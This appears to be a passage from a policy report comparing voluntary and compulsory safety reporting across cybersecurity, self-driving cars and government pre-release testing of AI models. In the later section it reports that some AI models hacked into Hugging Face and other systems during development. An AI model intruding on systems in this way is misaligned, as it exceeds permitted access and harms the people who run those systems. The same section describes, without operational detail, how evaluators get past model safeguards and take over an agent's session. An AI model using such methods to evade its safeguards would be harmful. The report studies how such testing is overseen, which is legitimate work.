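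The Biden administration denied that the work limited free speech. Peters accused Paul of confusing the Act with the agency with the same initials. Paul may understand the difference and see the renewal as his best chance to pass the amendment. Even if his concern about speech is valid, a ban on pressuring social media companies would not change how a bank reports a malicious email. American Airlines and its pilots' union had a similar opportunity when their reporting agreement came up for renewal during a labour dispute.

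A better argument for an expiry date is that it should make Congress review the law, but the deadlines have not done so. CNAS argues that they have led only to repeated lapses, and that Congress can amend a permanent law at any time. Critics worried in 2015 that companies would hand over people's private information, but according to the Congressional Research Service, recent reviews by inspectors general have not found that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act. Congress might still want to update the definitions, which do not specifically mention AI. Daniel wants them to cover distillation attacks, in which someone uses an AI model's answers to train a copy of it.

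Paul's position has little support from his own side. The Trump administration wants a straightforward extension, and in 2025 a House committee voted unanimously to renew the Act until 2035 with some changes. On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that only the House version of the bill includes one. Paul will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, expects his successor to be Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year renewal.

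### Reporting flaws before publishing them

A report of a software flaw resembles a safety test result more than a threat indicator does, because it describes a defect in a product, perhaps before anyone has exploited it. The person who finds the flaw often works for neither the manufacturer nor the government.

Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone can take over a popular home router without a password. If she publishes this at once, criminals can use the flaw before the owners have a fix, but the manufacturer may do nothing if she tells no one else. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which she tells the manufacturer privately and says when she will publish. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, normally gives manufacturers 90 days to produce a fix.

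If the manufacturer ignores her, or the flaw affects products from many companies, she can go to a coordinator such as CISA or the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The coordinator gives the manufacturers the technical details and tries to get them to release their fixes together. It then publishes a description of the flaw so that owners know they need to update. The Carnegie Mellon centre generally publishes 45 days after the report, even if there is no fix.

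The centre is a neutral recipient, like NASA in the pilots' scheme, because it cannot fine a manufacturer. But it can name the manufacturer publicly, whereas NASA removes names from its reports. The risk of being named gives companies a strong reason to cooperate without any law requiring it. Researchers also need some protection, because probing other people's software can expose them to legal action. Many companies promise not to sue anyone who follows their published rules for reporting flaws. This protection comes from the company with the faulty product, whereas the regulator granted immunity in the aviation and chemical schemes.

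The threat of publication works only because somebody outside the company knows about the flaw. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in its own testing can fix it quietly in the next update, and customers who put off updating won't know what they are risking. The manufacturer can also leave the flaw unfixed and hope nobody else finds it.

The 2015 Act reduces the legal risk of reporting a security vulnerability to the government, since it counts vulnerabilities as threat indicators. A manufacturer that reports its own flaw through the proper channel should be protected from lawsuits over the report, but it can still be sued over the flaw itself.

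In June 2026 an executive order directed the creation of a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws. The order also dealt with government testing of AI models by agreement. The Act then had less than four months left to run. A president cannot replace a liability shield by executive order, because only Congress can stop people from suing. A company deciding whether to use the clearinghouse therefore has to consider whether the Act will still be in force when it reports.

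The clearinghouse may also have trouble keeping up. CNAS notes that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, found thousands of vulnerabilities, many previously unknown, across every major operating system and web browser. According to Daniel, the National Institute of Standards and Technology no longer adds context to every published vulnerability, only to some. Automated Indicator Sharing has already shown that having many reports is of limited use if recipients cannot tell which ones matter to them.

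### A duty to report incidents

By 2022, Congress had decided that the government was not learning enough about successful attacks from voluntary sharing. It passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health and finance to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. The Congressional Research Service describes CIRCIA and the 2015 Act as complementary. Companies and agencies continually exchange warnings under the 2015 Act that may prevent an attack, and CIRCIA adds occasional company reports of attacks that have already happened.

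The duty does not apply until CISA issues a final rule setting out who must report and what. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover more than 300,000 organisations. Industry groups said this was far too many and that organisations would have to report minor incidents. They also complained that organisations would have to describe the same attack to several regulators, and that providing the required detail would take up the time of staff who were busy responding to it. CISA missed the law's October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026.

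The complaint about duplication is the strongest, because banks and listed companies already report many of the same incidents elsewhere. CIRCIA partly addresses this by exempting a company that has sent a substantially similar report to another agency, but only if that agency has agreed to share its reports with CISA. The complaint about detail is weaker, because a company can report what it knows within 72 hours and add the rest later.

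CIRCIA also combines a duty to report with protections like those in the 2015 Act. It exempts incident reports from public-records requests, whether compulsory or voluntary, and restricts how regulators can use them. A company therefore gets much the same protection for either kind of report, but it can no longer avoid the remaining risks of reporting by saying nothing. The duty covers only incidents and ransom payments, so a company that finds a dangerous flaw in its own product before any hacker does can still keep it to itself.

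## Self-driving cars: invited safety reports, then ordered crash reports

In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, invited developers of self-driving cars to publish reports on how they dealt with safety. In 2021 it ordered them, along with the makers of ordinary cars with advanced driver assistance, to report crashes. The safety reports remained voluntary, so a developer must tell NHTSA when its car hits someone but can still choose whether to disclose how it tested the car.

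### The 2017 invitation

NHTSA's guidance *Automated Driving Systems* invited developers to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" explaining how they handled 12 safety topics. The topics include the conditions a car is designed to drive in, how it detects objects, what it does when something fails, how the developer checked that it works, and how it behaves after a crash. NHTSA would link to each published assessment from an index on its website.

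NHTSA did not prescribe a format or ask for any particular data. To show how it checked that its car works, a developer could publish the failure rate of each version of its software or write that it tested thoroughly in simulation and on closed tracks. NHTSA would link to either report. It does not evaluate the reports, and its index page, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, warns that a listing is not an endorsement.

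NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that a self-assessment takes 600 hours of work, worth about $70,600. This is very little for a company building a self-driving car, yet by October 2024 only 27 of the 59 developers NHTSA had identified had published one. As far as NHTSA knew, none of the 27 had updated its full report, so a report might describe a car the company had stopped using years earlier. In August 2026 NHTSA's index listed 26 companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Ford and General Motors (GM). NHTSA had removed nine others because their links were dead.

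Some of the missing companies were small or far from putting a car on the road, but others were among the world's largest carmakers. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, quotes Honda as having "no plan to submit a self-assessment in the near future". Hyundai said it would not release anything yet, though Motional, its joint venture, later did. Toyota said it had tried to be transparent with NHTSA and would continue to explore filing a self-assessment. None of the three is on the index under its own name, and neither is Tesla. Tesla once had a good reason not to file, because the guidance covered only cars that can do all the driving themselves in at least some conditions, and Tesla sold driver assistance that a person had to supervise. But according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, Tesla now files compulsory reports about crashes of fully automated cars too.

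Developers had little to gain by publishing safety self-assessments. NHTSA publicly praised those that did, and some states said they might consider the self-assessments when deciding whether to allow testing. A state could have created a stronger incentive by refusing permits to companies that hadn't published one, but most permit holders in California had not. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Agency decries robotic car tests* (2019) reported 16 self-assessments and 62 permit holders.

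Ensar Becic of the NTSB described some of the reports as detailed and technical and others as "marketing brochures", according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for “Tractable, Credible” Safety Metrics* (2018) compared Uber's new report with the five that other developers had already released. Of those five, only Ford's mentioned measuring performance, and it did so once. A later scorecard, EE Times Europe's *AV Safety-Report Scorecard Reveals Gaps in Information* (2021), also found that the reports left out important information. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* says that the reports have very limited benefit and that many contain no meaningful safety or technical information, because they are voluntary and nobody evaluates them.

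### Why NHTSA would not make them compulsory

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was distracted. After investigating, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from anyone testing a self-driving car on public roads, and check whether each one described adequate safeguards.

NHTSA (2020) refused to require the reports, saying that developers did not agree on how to judge such information. It maintained that the voluntary approach was the best and quickest way to achieve transparency. The lack of agreement is a reasonable objection to grading the reports, but a weak one to requiring them. Even without an agreed measure of safety, NHTSA could have asked how many miles a company's cars had driven, how often they had crashed, or how the company made sure its test drivers were paying attention.

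Regulators also had reason not to rely on developers' descriptions alone. NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) describes an automated shuttle in Las Vegas whose operator had told NHTSA that a trained attendant would always be able to take control. The shuttle had a minor crash on its first day, and the NTSB found that the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller.

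When NHTSA renewed the scheme in 2025, the NTSB repeated its recommendation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, asked only that developers describe how and where they would publish data on their crashes and mileage. NHTSA replied that the renewal did not cover changes to the 2017 guidance and left the 12 topics as they were.

### What the 2021 order requires

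NHTSA could compel crash reports without a new law because the vehicle safety law already let it require anyone to file reports "by general or special order". This power allowed it to move from inviting safety reports to ordering crash reports in under four years, with the Standing General Order it issued on 29 June 2021. The EPA took nine years to replace its nanomaterials scheme with a rule.

The order applies to the companies NHTSA lists, including suppliers of automated driving equipment, companies that operate self-driving vehicles, and carmakers such as Honda and Hyundai. A crash counts if the automated system was on, or someone tried to turn it on, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. This includes crashes that the car contributed to without hitting anything itself.

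NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current deadlines.

| Most serious result of the crash | Self-driving car | Car with driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag going off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
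| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Other damage of $1,000 or less | No report | No report |

The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. A company can't delay its report on the grounds that it hasn't yet verified what happened. If it reports late, incompletely or untruthfully, it faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

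The order does not cover near misses. If a self-driving car brakes a few centimetres from a child, the company does not have to report it, although a comparable near miss in aviation is clearly the kind of event a pilot would report to NASA.

### Why the counts are not crash rates

NHTSA published the first crash counts in June 2022, covering about ten months. *Self-Driving Safety Check* gives a total of 130 crashes involving fully automated systems, of which Waymo reported 62 and Transdev, a shuttle operator, 34. Another 392 crashes involved driver assistance, and Tesla accounted for 273 of them.

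Waymo's total doesn't show that its cars were the most dangerous, because the order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drove. Suppose one company has 60 crashes in 6 million miles and another has 20 in half a million. The second company's cars crash four times as often per mile, even though they have a third as many crashes.

Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they hear about. Tesla's cars send data back to the company, which may explain much of its high number of reported crashes. Another carmaker might never learn that its system was on during a crash unless the driver complained or the police asked. The order therefore gives carmakers a perverse incentive to collect less data from their cars, because they then have fewer crashes to report. Polinsky and Shavell described a similar incentive for testing.

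Even with these faults, the order gave NHTSA information that the self-assessments had not. NHTSA learned about individual crashes soon enough to ask for video and other evidence, and it could look for the same failure in several reports. It also began to receive regular reports on driver assistance, which the 2017 invitation had left out even though people had already died in crashes while using it. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) writes that NHTSA used the reports to encourage several recalls of automated driving systems. The companies made these recalls voluntarily, but NHTSA already had details of the crashes and could have opened an investigation if they had refused.

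### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which GM mostly owned. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath it, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes what Cruise told NHTSA. In a video call the morning after the crash, Cruise employees summarised it without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems prevented the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed the written report that the order then required within a day. It again left out the dragging, although the form called for details of what happened after the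 crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but still did not mention the dragging in a further report ten days after the crash. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, Cruise first described the dragging in a report in November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had licensed the cars, said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the department the whole video. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country.

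A year later, in September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. By then it had added detail to its reports on four other crashes. In November it admitted a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it complied with the terms for three years. It also paid $112,500 to the California commission that regulates paid rides. These penalties were small compared with the loss of its permits. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

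In its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise maintained that it had reviewed the crash reasonably and in good faith. Cruise did hand over the full video on the first day, which suggests it wasn't planning to hide the dragging from NHTSA permanently. But that doesn't explain why it left the dragging out of a second written report after having more than a week to watch the video. Cruise also later admitted intent, which makes its claim of good faith hard to believe.

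Cruise's account was incomplete despite the order, but the order required it in writing, so NHTSA could compare it with the video. Nobody at NHTSA would have had the job of checking a similarly incomplete account of Cruise's cars in a self-assessment. GM had published a self-assessment, and how a car behaves after a crash was one of the 12 topics.

The settlement also required Cruise to report its mileage, fleet size, traffic violations and the measures it used to judge whether its cars were safe. This included information that NHTSA had declined to require from every developer. NHTSA can therefore ask for such information, at least from a company that has broken the rules.

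Comparing two databases can also reveal omissions. *A Snapshot of Cruise Crash Reporting Transparency* (2023) found 31 crashes from July and August 2023, seven of them with injuries, that Cruise had reported to NHTSA but that were missing from California's records. Cruise may have had no legal duty to report them to the state. If so, California officials were overseeing the cars with a much less complete record than federal officials had.

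### Lighter reporting from 2025

The Trump administration kept the order, despite speculation in early 2025 that it would repeal it, but relaxed it from 16 June. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the worst result was a towed vehicle. They are also exempt from reporting most minor bumps in which another vehicle hit a self-driving car. When several companies are responsible for the same vehicle, usually only one has to report.

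Peter Simshauser, NHTSA's chief counsel, said in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) that companies would be able to develop their vehicles faster and "spend less time on unnecessary process". Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that NHTSA had dropped some reports and done little about companies that fail to report crashes.

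There is a good case for exempting minor crashes from reporting. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that the old rules counted it as a crash when a car scraped its underside turning into a car park. IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and many minor incidents before they could compare self-driving cars with human drivers. The exemption for towed cars is harder to defend, since a crash that leaves a car unable to drive may have been a serious one in which the occupants were lucky. The five-day deadline probably matters less. Cruise left out the dragging both when it had one day to report and when it had ten, so lack of time was not its main problem.

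The public also sees less than NHTSA does. A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the description of what happened. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more deaths in crashes where Tesla had reported that one of its two driver-assistance systems was on, and questioned how much anyone could learn from the redacted records. Without those three parts, an outsider knows that somebody died but has little idea whether the system was at fault. A developer may have a fair reason to keep the workings of its software secret, but it is hard to see why a plain account of a fatal crash should be secret too.

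### The mileage that most companies withhold

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. The IIHS combined it with the compulsory crash reports and found that Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that other companies do not share their mileage, so the IIHS could not make this comparison for them.

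If the unravelling argument held, Waymo's rivals would have followed, starting with the next safest, but they have not. Some may have driven too few miles for a meaningful crash rate, so their silence doesn't prove that their rate is bad. NHTSA also takes no action against companies that withhold their mileage, and passengers choosing a robotaxi may not know that the figure is missing.

The IIHS wants NHTSA to require mileage from every company, and Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements. Waymo would gain from a rule that made its rivals publish figures it already publishes, but that doesn't make the proposal a bad one. The industry's trade association has proposed a national database, but the legislation has stalled in Congress. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, July 2026) reported that the administration was working on requirements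 for how self-driving cars behave on the road. Unless NHTSA extends it, the crash-reporting order will expire in April 2028, the same month as the agency's current approval to collect self-assessments.

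## Government testing of AI models by agreement

NHTSA invited companies to report and later ordered them to, but with AI the US government moved from an order to agreements. In 2023 it ordered the developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests, and in 2025 it withdrew the order. It now relies on agreements under which developers let officials test a model before its release. The order never gave officials that access. But in June 2026 the government forced a developer to take two models off the market, so developers now have to consider what might happen if they stopped cooperating.

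### A duty that lasted a year

In the summer of 2023, several developers pledged to have outsiders test their models. That October, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order required any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the Commerce Department about its plans, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. Few if any models had reached that size at the time.

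The order did not give officials the right to run their own tests. A company that had tested little had little to report. Polinsky and Shavell identified this weakness in rules that require disclosure but not testing.

In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had begun to compel reports. That September the department proposed a rule requiring them every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The department does not appear to have published any of the reports, so outsiders can't tell whether companies disclosed anything unwelcome. The reporting also lasted only a year, and hardly any models met the threshold for it, so it is poor evidence for or against compulsion.

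### From two agreements to five

By then OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to something more intrusive. They signed testing agreements in August 2024, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements were with the US AI Safety Institute, then a new part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Signing may have been a small concession, because the reporting duty still entitled officials to see the companies' test results. Both companies kept their agreements after the duty ended, which is stronger evidence that they were willing to be tested voluntarily.

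The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and renegotiated the two agreements. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models not yet released.

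Biden's order applied to every company above the threshold, but an agreement covers only the companies that sign one. For more than fifteen months after the order was revoked, Google DeepMind and xAI had no federal duty to report their tests and no announced agreement with the centre.

### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

A developer normally trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters to catch what the training misses. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI a version with these safeguards reduced or removed.

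Suppose evaluators give 50 hacking tasks to two versions of a new model, one with safeguards and one without. The version with safeguards, which ordinary customers would use, refuses 45 tasks and completes three of the other five. The version without safeguards completes 30, which shows what someone could do after stealing the model or finding a trick that gets past the safeguards. The evaluators therefore look for such tricks themselves. If they find one in ten minutes, a determined criminal could probably get the model's help with all 30 tasks.

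Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which a developer can't easily do on its own. For example, testers checking whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon need to know which of its answers are right, and most of a developer's staff aren't allowed to see that information.

The evaluators tell the developer what they find. In September 2025 OpenAI described two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. By combining the flaws with another kind of attack, CAISI's team could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. A company's own test report could omit such flaws because the company had never found them.

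The public learns much less than the developer. A company can't hide a bad result from officials who have access to its model, but those officials don't have to publish it. In late 2024 the American institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one OpenAI model. The American testers had got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known techniques, but the institutes didn't publish this until about a month after the model went on sale. Most of the 40 or more evaluations since have not led to a public report.

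### The order of June 2026

Trump privately signed a new order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, calls it a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had been due to sign on 21 May. He rejected that draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

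The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

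- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the partners, not before its public release as news reports often say, so the public may have to wait longer.

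The tests cover only hacking, so they would not apply to a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon, although CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements. The threshold is also classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the government will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A developer may therefore have to approach the government to learn whether the framework applies to its model.

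The order also states that nothing in its section on AI models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them. This reassured companies less than it might have, because it did not limit agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use the models. Anthropic said it could not separate users by nationality at short notice, and it disabled both models for everyone.

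According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, another American company had told senior officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risk and was not "based on a phone call." S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

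Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* gives a rather different impression of what CAISI thought. It traces the technique to a report by Amazon and describes a new classifier, a program that screens requests, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also says that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is puzzling that the government wanted the models withdrawn. Perhaps the evaluators thought the safeguards were strong but the models' abilities were too dangerous to allow even a small gap. Both accounts come from parties with a position to defend, and a public report from CAISI could have settled what it thought.

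The department first let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, then relaxed the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiations. The new classifier made the attack harder, but Anthropic admits that it also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

The department's power to do this is doubtful. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, it had treated remote access to software as something other than an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to have the letter set aside.

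Two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI's own tests had not put the model in the company's most serious category of hacking risk. According to Fortune (2026), the model had found the beginnings of an attack on Firefox and Chrome but had not produced a working one. OpenAI complied but said this was not how it preferred to release models.

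OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His statement is the clearest sign that government review has changed a major model before its general release, but the evidence is weaker because neither side has described the changes.

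Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need permission. This was formally correct, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products and had good reason to wait until officials were satisfied.

### The framework nobody may copy

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline and showed it to a group of companies on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The companies had commented on an earlier draft but were not allowed to scan or photograph the final text. Some of those following the process are essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' September report *Scoop* (2026).

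Outsiders know of the contents through people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the day of the meeting, reported that the framework covers only closed models, which users can't download. A covered model must have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the text does not clearly define either term. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with restricted employee access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several offices carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release.

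Leaving out open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. A developer can add a safeguard to a closed model after release, as Anthropic did, or switch the model off. It can do neither to copies that other people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters more for an open model. Competition with China may explain the exclusion, since an American review would slow American open models but not Chinese ones.

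The preference for nearly finished models means that officials test roughly what customers will get, but by then the developer may have been using the model internally for months. In July, OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar intrusions by its own models. A review in the last month before release comes too late to prevent harm during development. The framework also lacks a process for companies to report publicly on incidents that unreleased models cause, although EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

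The White House has given little reason for keeping the framework's text private. The order classifies the tests but not the framework. One official said the government does not have to "broadcast" something just because it is unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology.

In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The coalition was concerned that secrecy could entrench the largest developers, because smaller and open-source companies mostly had no part in the discussions (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). CBS News found the text still unpublished on 10 September,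 and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, since a company could learn who reviews its model, how long they may take and what happens if they have concerns without gaining any way to cheat. Secrecy also protects companies that don't take part, because customers who can't tell whether a model was covered can't treat its developer's silence as a bad sign. Dye's investors were in a similar position, since they could not tell which managers had information to hide.

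### The September accord

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the main AI companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised internal controls on their models, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May, did not sign this one. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

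The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed to set deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
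| Say when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The dates at least let people check whether a company has hired an auditor. But no date is set for the auditor to finish, and none of the dated promises requires a company to send the findings to the government. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as food companies do with the experts who judge their ingredients safe. A good auditor could still find serious faults, but without a duty to publish the findings or show them to an official, the government may learn very little of what the auditors tell companies' boards.

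The accord is still stronger than the chemical industry's Responsible Care pledge was at first, since that had neither penalties nor outside auditors.

### A small centre moves closer to the White House

CAISI, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, has a budget of $10 million a year. OpenAI used 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to look for ways to attack GPT-5.6 before its release. If an hour on one chip costs about $2, this one kind of test on one model cost $1.4 million, about a seventh of the centre's annual budget. The centre can't match the developers' own testing and has to choose what to examine, so its access to classified knowledge and unprotected models matters even more.

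It has also had trouble keeping a director. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer has some interest in a capable examiner, because a good result from a weak examiner is of little use to the developer.

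In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in which a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. In November former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

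Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy on powerful AI systems. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

Both sides may be right. The agencies that tested GPT-5.6 could influence its release only because somebody in the White House was prepared to call OpenAI. Evaluators with no route to that person might find a serious danger and see nothing happen, as controllers at Reagan National Airport did when they warned the FAA about the helicopter route there. But closeness to the White House also makes it easier for a president's staff to soften a result, or to exaggerate one about a company they dislike. While the centre published its reports, outside researchers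 could compare them with other tests of the same model. Since it stopped, nobody outside the process can check for interference, which makes the critics' fear much more serious.

The change also makes the centre a less neutral recipient. Like NASA, CAISI could not punish anyone, but according to Kessler, its department used CAISI's assessment to restrict Anthropic's models. Developers have not publicly withdrawn in response. One reason may be that they have less to gain than pilots from keeping quiet. A pilot's mistake may never be discovered, but a developer has to release a model to sell it, and officials can then test it like any other customer.

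### The British institute

Britain set up its own institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. At a summit that month, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind had allowed the institute some early testing but that other major developers had not yet done so. A Meta executive objected to companies having to satisfy each country separately. Britain had no law to compel developers, and the promise was vague enough for a company to say it was still working out the details.

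By the end of 2024, the British institute and its American counterpart were testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models together before release. Both companies had signed agreements with the American institute that August, and the prospect of a single joint process may have helped persuade them to work with the British one too. The British institute had also had a year to hire experts whose findings developers would want.

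Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of the American centre. It also still publishes reports, including a *Frontier AI Trends Report* on what models can do.

The AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to work with developers on practices that could later become formal technical standards, and that it is not trying to impose requirements on them. It also argues that risks now appear earlier, during a model's development, which is a good reason to doubt that a test just before release is enough.

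The British institute is closer to a neutral recipient than CAISI is. Unlike NASA, though, it can publicly criticize a company by name. Developers still give it access, which suggests that they value its testing, or at least that the risk of criticism isn't enough to make them withdraw.

### What a developer gains, and what refusing might cost

A developer that takes part gets free testing by people with skills and secret information it lacks. It can tell customers about a favourable result, as Anthropic did with CAISI's opinion of its safeguards. It may also learn what worries officials early enough to fix it privately.

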